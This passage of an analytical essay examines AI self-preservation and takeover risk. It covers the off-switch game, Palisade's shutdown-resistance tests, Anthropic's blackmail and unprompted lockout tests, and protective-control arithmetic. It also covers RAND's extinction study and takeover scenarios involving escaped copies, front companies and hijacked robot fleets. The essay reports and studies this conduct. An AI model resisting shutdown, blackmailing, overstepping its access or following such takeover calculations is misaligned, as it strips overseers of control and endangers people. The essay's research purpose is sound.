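Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues asked whether designers could remove this incentive. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but has incomplete information about what that is.

Suppose the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. The person knows its actual value and decides rationally.

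| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the decision to the person, who will stop it only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, a robot like this never gains by disabling its off switch, however confident it is that the action is good.

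The result changes if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10 and expects the person to wrongly stop it one time in ten. Letting the person decide is worth 9 on average and acting at once is worth 10, so the robot acts. Now suppose the robot gives the action a probability *q* of being good, worth +10, and otherwise expects it to be bad, worth −20. If the person decides wrongly one time in ten whether the action is good or bad, letting the person decide is worth 11*q* − 2 and acting at once is worth 30*q* − 20, so the robot bypasses the person once *q* exceeds about 95 per cent.

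A robot should sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot with too much confidence in its own judgement may treat adults like the toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. That uncertainty is not always enough, and the robot may lose it as it learns more about people.

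The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person. If it had some other goal, it would learn nothing useful from the person's decision, and the switch would just be in its way. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if it stays on will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. Thorstad answers that people normally ask the agent to shut down before they press the button. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. An urgent request to shut down also suggests that something may be badly wrong, which gives an agent that cares about the consequences a reason to comply. But an agent that didn't care about people or their wishes could ignore the request, so Thorstad's answer, like the game, depends on what training has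 made the agent care about.

Other researchers try to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid without favouring longer or shorter runs. Thorstad worries that this indifference makes agents perform worse. In his example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, long enough to collect a second coin. An indifferent agent presses it only about half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. A company might well decide not to accept that loss in performance, and could then end up with self-preserving AI without wanting it.

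### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

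An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told to accept shutdown even if that interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified the strengthened instruction for three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained how the models should let the shutdown happen, and also when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe and replace them with a more capable system.

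In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's summary of its wider study, which found at least some willingness to do harm in models from every major provider it tested. The harm included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time, before the security incidents of 2026.

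People can also train self-preservation into a model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples that treated continued operation as worth preserving, because shutdown would lose things like working relationships and unfinished work. The models then went through 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One that scored 8 contained clear arguments for keeping the model running, but no refusal or deception. The researchers chose these training examples deliberately, but a company that trains on an enormous amount of text could include similar ones without knowing it.

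### Self-preservation, task completion or role-play

The Palisade models may have just been trying to finish their work. They had a list of problems to solve and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt them. The DeepMind result supports this, because a model that valued its survival should have resisted more when it learned that people were going to wipe and replace it. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that some agents sacrificed their own working environments to pass information to others.

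Finishing a task isn't entirely a rival explanation, however, because Omohundro and Russell predicted that a machine would stay on for the sake of its task. The key question is whether the model was choosing between two instructions that seemed to conflict or would have kept resisting once it understood what people wanted. o3 and GPT-5 almost always stopped when told to, which suggests they were choosing between instructions. Grok 4 is harder to explain that way, because it usually continued even after the researchers had told it to put shutdown before its task.

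Role-play is a more natural explanation of the blackmail. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about threatened machines that fight back, and a scenario with an affair and a five o'clock deadline resembles fiction. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. So it was not just playing along with what it recognised as a test. But a model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour, and it could follow a familiar story without identifying it as fiction. Even if it were only acting out a story, a model with access to a real email account would send real emails.

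Thorstad doubts that the Palisade results show much about catastrophe. They come from one study of one task, the resistance did no significant harm, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after an explicit instruction not to resist. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is too generous, since two of the twelve, o3 and GPT-5, resisted about as often as Grok 4 before that instruction was added. The three models that resisted this often were also the most capable, but three are too few to establish a trend. Even a 2 per cent rate would mean 20,000 failures in a million shutdowns, though most might be harmless and easy to correct.

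### What permission has to do with the motive

Self-preserving behaviour can appear without anyone asking for it. Palisade told models to solve maths problems and gave them no instruction to survive, but the most capable ones still usually avoided shutdown. This counts against the claim that designers must build the behaviour in, but it doesn't show that the models have a lasting drive to exist. The behaviour depended on the task and the wording of the instructions, and clearer wording removed nearly all of it. People therefore influence the self-preservation motive through ordinary decisions about training and instructions, often without realising it. The success of clear instructions is somewhat reassuring for gradualists, as long as later models don't learn to comply only when they expect resistance to fail.

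A motive to keep running also doesn't give an AI the ability to do so, least of all against a determined company or government. Palisade's models could keep running only because the experiment gave them access to a computer on which they could interfere with the shutdown. A chatbot with the same disposition and no such access could argue for its survival, but its operator could still close the program.

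But the abilities people give an AI can affect whether it acts on the motive. In the example where success was worth 100, the AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 40 per cent. An AI that had always cooperated because its chance was only 30 per cent would have reason to try if new passwords and connections raised that chance to 50 per cent, even though its goals hadn't changed.

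## Whether an order to protect people could become a reason to rule them

Unlike self-preservation, which can appear in an AI that nobody asked to survive, protective control starts when people order an AI to keep them from harm, and few orders sound safer. Novelists wrote about this kind of control long before anyone had a machine capable of it, and their plots depend heavily on what people had already handed over to machines.

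### What people hand over in the stories

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They count even a small risk of injury as harm, so they forbid anything dangerous and watch everything people do. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy under supervision. The town lets the humanoids in because they work for nothing. Within a day they are everywhere, and they soon replace police officers and bank tellers. Their inventor built them after a war destroyed his planet. He made sure that no human could exploit them, so he can't stop them either. Williamson later traced the story's feeling to his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico. His frightened mother kept him in a crib too long, and he felt overprotected by people he loved too much to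 hate.

The First Law for Isaac Asimov's fictional robots forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It takes priority over obeying orders. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), people have put four computers called the Machines in charge of the world's economy. The Machines read the First Law as covering humanity as a whole, and conclude that humanity needs them. They therefore make deliberate mistakes that damage their opponents' businesses and careers, and keep the reason secret so that nobody will resist.

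Asimov turned this reading into a law in *Robots and Empire* (1985). Two robots work out a Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Nobody orders them to adopt it. By then, people have filled whole planets with robot servants, but only the two robots know that one of them, Giskard, can alter human minds. He uses this power to stop a man who plans to destroy the Earth's population. He then lets the man's accomplice slowly make the Earth radioactive, because Giskard believes humanity will do better if it has to leave the planet.

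*Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, by the consultant Roger Clarke (1993), examined Asimov's stories as thought experiments in engineering. Clarke noted that a human character immediately objects to the Zeroth Law, asking "What is your 'humanity' but an abstraction?" A robot can see whether it has hurt a particular person, but it has to estimate whether it has hurt humanity, and nobody can easily check the estimate. Clarke also observed that Asimov's robots, unlike those of earlier writers, can take over without using force.

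In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), one government decision is enough to let a computer take over the world. The United States of North America gives Colossus irreversible control of its nuclear weapons, expecting an unemotional machine to keep the peace. Colossus links with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the link, it fires a missile at the Soviet Union. It then rules to prevent war, and when technicians try to disable the missiles during routine maintenance, it fires one at Los Angeles.

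The 2004 film *I, Robot* uses Asimov's laws but adds an uprising. By 2035, robots do public service jobs worldwide, and the newest models have a permanent network link to their manufacturer. The company's central computer, VIKI, decides that people will wipe themselves out if left alone. It reasons that the laws justify preventing this, and uses the link to make the robots impose a curfew.

These plots mostly fit the sequence reading of the gradualist objection, because large changes come before the takeover or make it possible. They give less support to the idea that those changes would warn people. The humanoids are excellent workers, the Machines keep the world prosperous, and the government expects Colossus to make everyone safer. The characters don't first gain experience with the annoying and grumpy machines that Brooks expects. But novelists decide when their characters notice a problem,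 so the stories aren't evidence of how likely real people are to miss one.

Clarke describes a case from Asimov's early fiction that is easier to imagine today, in which a robot takes control of one room rather than the world. The robot can keep an energy beam steadier than its human colleagues can, so it shuts them out of the control room for everyone's safety. It may be right that this is safer.

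### The arithmetic of protection

Suppose an AI plans for a town and tries to make *D* + *λC* as small as possible. *D* is the number of deaths in a year, *C* is the amount of freedom people lose, and *λ* is how many extra deaths the planner would accept to save one unit of freedom. If it leaves people alone, *D* is 100 and *C* is 0, so the total is 100. If it controls where they go, what they eat and whether they drive, *D* falls to 20 but *C* rises to 50. Control is then the better plan whenever

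20 + 50*λ* < 100,

which means whenever *λ* is below 1.6.

The planner can reach this result without hostility towards anyone. An engineer who forgot about freedom would have set *λ* to 0, and one who remembered might still set *λ* too low, since nobody can look up the correct value. Most people accept seat belts and speed limits, so they will give up some freedom to save lives, but they would refuse to live under Williamson's humanoids.

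Milder measures make control less attractive. If speed limits and free health checks cut deaths to 60 and cost only 5 units of freedom, control beats them only when *λ* is below about 0.89. A planner that gives freedom a moderate weight would then choose the milder measures, as many governments do, but one that gives it no weight would still choose control, which cuts deaths to 20.

The planner may also fail to take control. Leave the milder measures aside, and suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, while a failed attempt leaves people free but adds 40 deaths. The expected total is then

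*p*(20 + 50*λ*) + 140(1 − *p*).

This is below 100 only if *p* is greater than 40 ÷ (120 − 50*λ*).

| Weight on freedom (*λ*) | Total if control succeeds | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | above 33% |
| 0.5 | 45 | above 42% |
| 1 | 70 | above 57% |
| 1.5 | 95 | above 89% |
| 2 | 120 | never worthwhile |

Even a planner that gives no weight to freedom should leave people alone if its chance of success is below one third. As with self-preservation, permission changes *p*, the chance of success, but not the motive. A planner with *λ* at 1 that can only send messages to people's phones might have a 5 per cent chance of controlling the town, so its best option is to keep sending messages about smoking. If the town later connects it to the door locks, the ambulances and a fleet of police drones, its chance might rise to 60 per cent. The expected total from an attempt would then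 be 98, slightly better than leaving people alone.

This makes it harder to learn from early systems. While *p* is 5 per cent, a planner with *λ* at 1 behaves the same as one with *λ* at 2, which would never attempt control. A small trial, such as putting each in charge of one care home's doors, might reveal the difference, but not if the planner with *λ* at 1 expected the staff to correct it.

The planner's reason to attempt control also depends on the period over which it counts deaths. If control would last ten years and a failed attempt would still add 40 deaths only once, the possible saving is ten times larger, so a planner with *λ* at 0 needs about a 5 per cent chance of success instead of one third. An AI that manages one night's ambulance rota has much less reason to attempt control than one with orders to protect a city's future, even if both have the same abilities.

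### Writing a better order

The obvious remedy is to define harm so that it includes the loss of freedom. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) showed how difficult even a small part of that job is. They began with ordinary failures, such as a robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, and a program that is told to free up disk space and deletes files that nobody can replace.

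They proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule describes a condition the agent must never make false, such as "every file is either on the disk or on a backup tape". Before adding a step to its plan, the agent checks whether the step could break the rule. If deleting a file would break it, the agent can copy the file to tape first or look for another plan. A "restore" rule covers things the agent may disturb while it works but should put back afterwards, such as files it has decompressed. People's orders override restore rules but not dont-disturb rules.

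A dont-disturb rule forbids the agent from causing new violations but doesn't require it to repair existing ones. If the rule protects someone's files from being read and one is already readable, the agent can leave it alone. This makes the rule much safer than an order to minimise harm. Under a dont-disturb rule about freedom of movement, an AI could not lock a door that residents had been free to open, however many falls or deaths the lock might prevent.

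Asimov's First Law also covers inaction, and Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents a person from harming herself. A computer that asks whether the user really wants to delete every file is mildly vigilant. A designer could make an agent more vigilant by extending its rules to cover the actions of a named person, or of everyone. Weld and Etzioni warned that an agent that doesn't know what other people are trying to do might start cleaning a kitchen while the cook is still using it. They also guessed that people would find vigilance extremely annoying. And they thought that because the agent can't see everything, it might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. If nobody could switch such an agent off, it might become like Williamson's humanoids.

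Dropping the duty to prevent harm would avoid much of this, but it would also let robots allow harm they could prevent. In Asimov's first robot story, as Clarke recounts it, a robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A robot that was only forbidden to hurt people might have left her there. In another story, officials remove the duty because robots keep "rescuing" workers from short and fairly harmless exposures to radiation. A robot without the duty could drop a heavy weight towards someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to catch it. This trick wouldn't work in Weld and Etzioni's system, because they assume that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They knew the assumption was unrealistic and listed relaxing it among the most important problems left to solve.

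Etzioni later proposed new rules. The first, according to Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated*, is that an AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator. A care home manager who has no right to lock residents in would have no right to let an AI do it. The rule relies on human law to balance safety against freedom, which is sensible while people still make the law. It would offer little protection if people came to depend on AI to write and enforce the law.

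Weld and Etzioni, like the gradualists, expected society to reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. Companies have since adopted such agents, although alignment remains unsolved.

### Understanding an order without adopting its purpose

Nick Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine fulfils its goal in a way that violates what its designers intended. In his example from *Superintelligence*, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the designers change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. An order to minimise deaths has a similar flaw. Everyone who is born eventually dies, so a planner that looked far enough ahead could reduce the number of deaths by preventing births. In the 1974 Soviet film *Teens in the Universe*,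 robots try to make people happy by removing the traits that seem to prevent happiness, including the urge to have children, and the population dies out.

These examples come from a time when people imagined giving an AI its goal as a line of code or a short sentence. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and usually interpret ordinary requests correctly. Few would treat "keep my grandmother safe" as a request to imprison her, and GPT-4o rejected the plan in Russell's example to cure cancer by giving everyone tumours. So it is no longer plausible that a highly capable AI would rule people simply because it misunderstood the word "protect".

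Bostrom had anticipated part of this reply. The AI in his example may know that its designers didn't want electrodes in their brains, but its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant. Similarly, a tax adviser can understand what a legislature intended by a law and use that understanding to find a way round it. It therefore matters whether training makes an AI act on the intended meaning, not just whether the AI can describe it.

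Language models give some reason for optimism here too. Developers train them to follow people's intentions, and in everyday use the models mostly do. But, as Christiano warned, tests can reward a model that only seems well behaved.

Even an AI that sincerely wanted what people want would have to decide what that was. Human writing includes many arguments for overruling people for their own good, and not all of them are bad. Parents stop toddlers from running into the road, and governments quarantine people during epidemics. An AI that had learned its values from human writing could conclude, without misunderstanding anyone, that a larger danger justified stricter control. It would be taking one side in an old political argument, and it might have the power to impose its view.

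### Models that intervened unasked

In 2025, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 produced behaviour that resembles protective control on a small scale. Its report, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, describes scenarios in which users were doing something seriously wrong. Testers gave the model access to a command line, through which it could operate a computer, and an instruction such as "take initiative". It frequently took very bold action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement to expose the wrongdoing.

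The testers had invited it to act on its own and given it the means, though nobody had ordered it to do either of these things. Anthropic said the behaviour had appeared only in tests that combined wide access to tools with special instructions of this kind. Such permission is easy to give, since it takes only a few words in the instructions and access to a command line, and a user might give it just to get a program written faster.

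When a model emails the police, people still decide what happens next, but when it locks users out, it makes the decision itself and takes away their means of reversing it. Only the lockout is much like Asimov's robot in the control room, and even that falls far short of ruling anyone. The tests show that a model may act against its user to prevent harm, but not that it would try to keep control afterwards.

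A model can also be wrong about the harm. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* reports that Anthropic thought such intervention might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. Suppose a hospital's fraud team writes fake records for a training exercise, and an AI agent finds the records but not the email explaining them. A human employee would probably ask a colleague before calling the police, but an agent ordered to prevent harm might see patients apparently in danger and think it had no time to ask.

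### Rules that put human oversight first

Developers have responded partly by writing down which considerations their models should put first. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, generally puts support for human oversight above the model's own ethical judgement. The company's reason is that training might give a model mistaken values without anyone noticing, including the model. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist correction to get its way. For now, the constitution also tells Claude to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, similarly forbids them to make enforcing law or morality a goal of their own.

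This nearly reverses Asimov's order of priority. His robots had to put protecting people above obeying them, so they could overrule people for their own good. Anthropic's constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make biological weapons. These restrict only what Claude itself does, so it must never help with such an attack but has no duty to prevent every attack by whatever means it can find. Claude can obey all the prohibitions at once by refusing to act, and none of them gives it a reason to seize a laboratory. For much the same reason, Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules can never conflict with one another.

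Putting oversight first has drawbacks. If a factory's managers ignored a gas leak, a model that followed these rules could warn them and refuse to falsify the safety log, but it could not take over the valves. How well the rules protect people also depends on who does the overseeing. A government that wanted to confine its citizens for their own safety might find an obedient AI more useful than one with scruples, although a model that was allowed to refuse might still decline to help.

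A model can also understand a written rule without adopting it, and Palisade's tests of Grok 4 showed that an explicit instruction may not be enough. If training works, the AI will not consider trying to take control, whatever its chance of success. If training produces only a strong reluctance, permission still matters. In the town example, suppose that a planner with *λ* at 0 dislikes disobeying people as much as it dislikes 30 deaths. If control would last one year, this raises the chance of success it needs from 33 to 58 per cent. If control would last ten years, the same reluctance raises it only from about 5 to about 8 per cent, and a few more passwords might improve the planner's chances by that much.

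## What an AI would need before it could overpower humanity

An AI with a motive to take control would still need the means to do it. If it could get them all without society's help, it would not need society's permission. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study RAND published in May 2025, examines what an AI would need to kill everyone.

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis, which was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of civilisation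 as extinction if people survived it.

The researchers examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease, but could not say whether it was likely. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

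Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough to wipe out humanity, because people could move as far as the poles. But factories could in principle make enough of other gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, to leave nowhere habitable. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that the RAND study called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

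Vermeer's summary is that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone. His team's findings are somewhat less comforting. They tested the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI could do this, found one that might disprove it, and could not rule out another. They also accepted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

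The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that nothing would confine a superintelligence to the three routes that RAND's researchers had thought of. A commenter answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of another route. There may be routes that RAND missed, but pointing to unknown ones doesn't help anyone estimate how likely extinction is. RAND's list of what an AI would need is more useful, because much of it would apply to other routes too.

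### Who would supply the four requirements?

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all of the following, and that its attempt would fail if any were missing:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.

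Society could give an AI the aim unintentionally. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take a long and deliberate effort, but he also says that developers might unintentionally create an AI with all four requirements. The effort would then be deliberate even though nobody had meant to build a system that would make it. Neither self-preservation nor protective control starts from a wish for human extinction. A self-preserving AI would have to conclude that living people were a danger it couldn't manage in any other way, and an AI with orders to protect people would normally aim to keep them alive.

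Society could give an AI control of physical systems, or the AI could take control without permission. RAND's account of nuclear weapons includes both possibilities. A government might give permission by deliberately bringing AI into its launch decisions. An AI might also break into the systems if safeguards had weakened, or use false messages about an enemy or false sensor data to trick officials into using their own authority over the weapons.

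A model's ability to persuade and deceive largely grows with its general ability. Developers would struggle to build a model that writes excellent sales emails but can't write a convincing fraudulent one. People have more control over whom a model can reach. A model with millions of users would have to deceive only a few of them, and it would have far fewer chances to do so if it could talk only to its developers.

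The ability to keep working without people is the hardest requirement for an AI to meet by itself, because it takes robots that can do skilled physical work, and people would have to build the first ones. They might do so for ordinary commercial reasons, or an AI might have to get the robots built without revealing what they were for.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people. By defeat, he meant that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left the question of motive for later and asked readers to suppose that AI systems with human-like skills in research and planning had, for some reason, agreed to overthrow humanity.

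Karnofsky's main point is that there could be a great many of them. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. Divided among copies, that is enough for 300 million of them to work for a year each, about 6 per cent as many as the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and multiply. Forethought's estimate for a leading model in early 2025 was only hundreds of thousands of copies, but Karnofsky was imagining an AI trained in about 2036.

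These copies would exist only on servers, which people could switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. He describes how they might get one in two scenarios.

In the first scenario, people use AI systems throughout the economy, perhaps including in cars, robots and military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, waiting for a good moment to revolt. Some recruit human allies who buy land and servers in their own names. Others find security holes in the company that runs them and use its servers for other purposes, while making it look as if the servers are doing profitable work.

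In the second world, people are cautious and run very few human-level AIs. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous in many ways, because any AI that escaped would have large amounts of computing power available and few other AIs competing for it. A single system could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people and start earning money. It might look to an outsider like a small trading firm renting computers.

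This second world directly challenges the strict reading of "require", because society has changed very little in it. It also relies on more unproven steps, and Karnofsky calls his account speculative. An AI that earns a million dollars through a front company could plausibly stay hidden. But to overpower the world's armies it would have to grow enormously, and it would eventually be ordering transformers, hiring builders and applying for grid connections. Somebody could ask questions each time, although a well-run front company might answer them convincingly.

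### Two stories in which the AI waits

*AI 2027* (2025) describes very rapid AI progress, so it is a good test of whether fast-takeoff scenarios can do without society's permission. By June 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 250,000 copies of its AI, and its research is advancing ten times faster than it would without them. The US president asks whether it is safe to connect such systems to military command networks. Officials agree that data centres should have an emergency shutdown system in case an AI goes rogue. But they are afraid of losing to China, and they draw up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain if the country's lead is in danger. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

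The story then has two endings. In one, the United States slows down and brings in outside oversight. In the other, the race continues and the government uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly and build robots. The AI is deceiving the government but needs to apply little pressure. *AI 2027* says of the rollout that "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". The AI uses its skill at planning and persuasion to keep the rollout going smoothly, and the people who still oppose it lose credibility. The AI kills everyone with a biological weapon only after people have built enough robots for it.

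So even in one of the best-known fast scenarios, governments let the AI have factories and robots before the catastrophe. This supports the sequence reading, since large social changes come first. But it offers gradualists little reassurance, because officials in the story make these changes knowingly, even though they have already considered the possibility of a rogue AI and far more people dislike OpenBrain than like it.

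Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which secretly copies itself outside the company's control. It steals money, pays for computers and manipulates people into working for it. It still needs human workers to keep its machines running, so it causes an epidemic rather than trying to kill everyone at once. The survivors come to rely on AI to find treatments and on robots to replace lost workers. Humanity dies later, when Sable has built technology that makes people unnecessary.

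Society gives permission in this story too, but only because the AI has created the need for it. Brooks assumed that the world would change for other reasons before dangerous machines arrived. Sable is already dangerous when the large changes begin, so those changes can't serve as an early warning. The plot depends on Sable hiding its escape and then causing an epidemic that people don't trace to an AI. The book presents this as an illustration rather than a prediction, and a reader who doubts either step can reasonably doubt the rest.

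### What each scenario takes for granted

Other writers have imagined takeovers that start with much less permission from society, or much more. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a single system capable enough to break into computers around the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and design weapons that are cheap to build. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagined AI systems that stop cooperating when they are already helping to run police forces and armies. Andrew Critch has described a "production web", in which companies automate every job up to chief executive and trade mainly with one another. The companies gradually use up resources that people need to live, and nobody manages to stop them.

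The table shows what people have already granted in each scenario when AI begins to act against them.

| Scenario | Legal authority | Access to systems | Physical means | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | None | Its developer's computers | None | None |
| Karnofsky, few AIs | None | Very little; it breaks in | None; human allies provide them | Very little |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | None | Its developer's computers | None at first, robots later | Little at first, much more after the epidemic |
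| *AI 2027*, race ending | Growing influence over government | Wide, including government | Factories and many robots | High |
| Karnofsky, many AIs | A role in company decisions | Wide | Vehicles, robots, perhaps weapons | High |
| Christiano | Policing and other public duties | Wide | Machines used by police and armies | Very high |
| Critch | Control of companies | Wide | Factories and supply chains | Very high |

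Scenarios in which people grant AI little permission have to assume a much more capable AI. Bostrom's system needs almost nothing from society because it can outthink everyone. Christiano's systems need far less ability because they already hold the important jobs and may only have to stop obeying. Scenarios in which people grant a lot of permission have to assume instead that people keep handing over control for years, although some can see the danger. The usual explanation is competition between firms or countries.

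No scenario refutes the strict reading, because imagining a route doesn't show that it would work. But Bostrom's scenario and Karnofsky's cautious world make that reading hard to defend with confidence, because anyone who holds it has to explain what would stop a much more capable AI from taking what it lacked. Nobody knows how capable an AI would need to be to do that. The rows in which people grant a lot don't prove the sequence reading either, because the writers chose what to imagine.

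### Power, chips and repairs

Even a very capable AI runs on machines that people maintain. Technicians replace failed chips and cooling pumps, engineers repair power lines after storms, and others keep power stations supplied and running. The Sociable quotes RAND's conclusion that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Some of the equipment an AI depends on would fail much sooner than the rest. Suppose an AI has 100,000 chips, a tenth of the working ones fail each year, and nobody replaces them. It would have a little under half left after seven years and about 1,000 after 44 years. If it could manage with 1,000, a chip shortage would not stop it for decades. Electricity would be a far more urgent problem, because a power grid could fail within days of losing its operators, and backup generators would soon run out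 of fuel. Solar panels and batteries would last longer, but something would still have to replace the broken parts.

A small AI with a few capable robots and a warehouse of spares might outlast humanity by years. To last indefinitely, it would need to make new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using materials and extremely precise machines from suppliers in many countries. Those suppliers rely on mines, refineries and chemical plants. An AI economy could do without farms, hospitals and schools, but it would need much of the rest of industry, run by robots that could also repair and replace one another.

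How much of this an AI needs depends on what it wants. If it wants to keep running for its own sake or to finish a very long task, it has a strong reason to wait until robots can do everything, as the AI in *AI 2027* does. Waiting is also risky, since its developers might replace it or a rival might act first. An AI that didn't mind shutting down afterwards would only have to last until it had killed the remaining survivors, and RAND's requirement covers only that period. On RAND's warming route, it might not even have to last that long. The Sociable lists the requirements for that route as large-scale manufacturing, secrecy and the aim of wiping out humanity, and the gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years without further effort. Vermeer nevertheless says that an AI would have to meet all four requirements to succeed.

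### Robots that already have other jobs

An AI might be able to take over a large robot workforce that people had built for ordinary reasons. Some of the same RAND researchers point out in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) that millions of robots are already in use, counting self-driving vehicles, drones and machines in homes and businesses. An attacker who found a weakness common to many of them might be "one software update or hack away" from controlling them all.

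Companies already update whole fleets of vehicles together, as Waymo did after the San Francisco power cut. Someone who broke into such a company could use the same method to change every vehicle at once.

But today's robots are mostly specialists. A driverless taxi, for example, can block a road or hit someone but can't replace a pump. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI. Onboard computing matters because a robot that relies on a distant data centre may become useless if somebody cuts the connection. They described the market for humanoid robots in September 2025 as still at an early stage, with many of the leading makers in China. According to Brooks, nobody has yet shown a robot that can get around almost any American home, and a robot workforce that could maintain a power grid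 and a chip industry is even further off.

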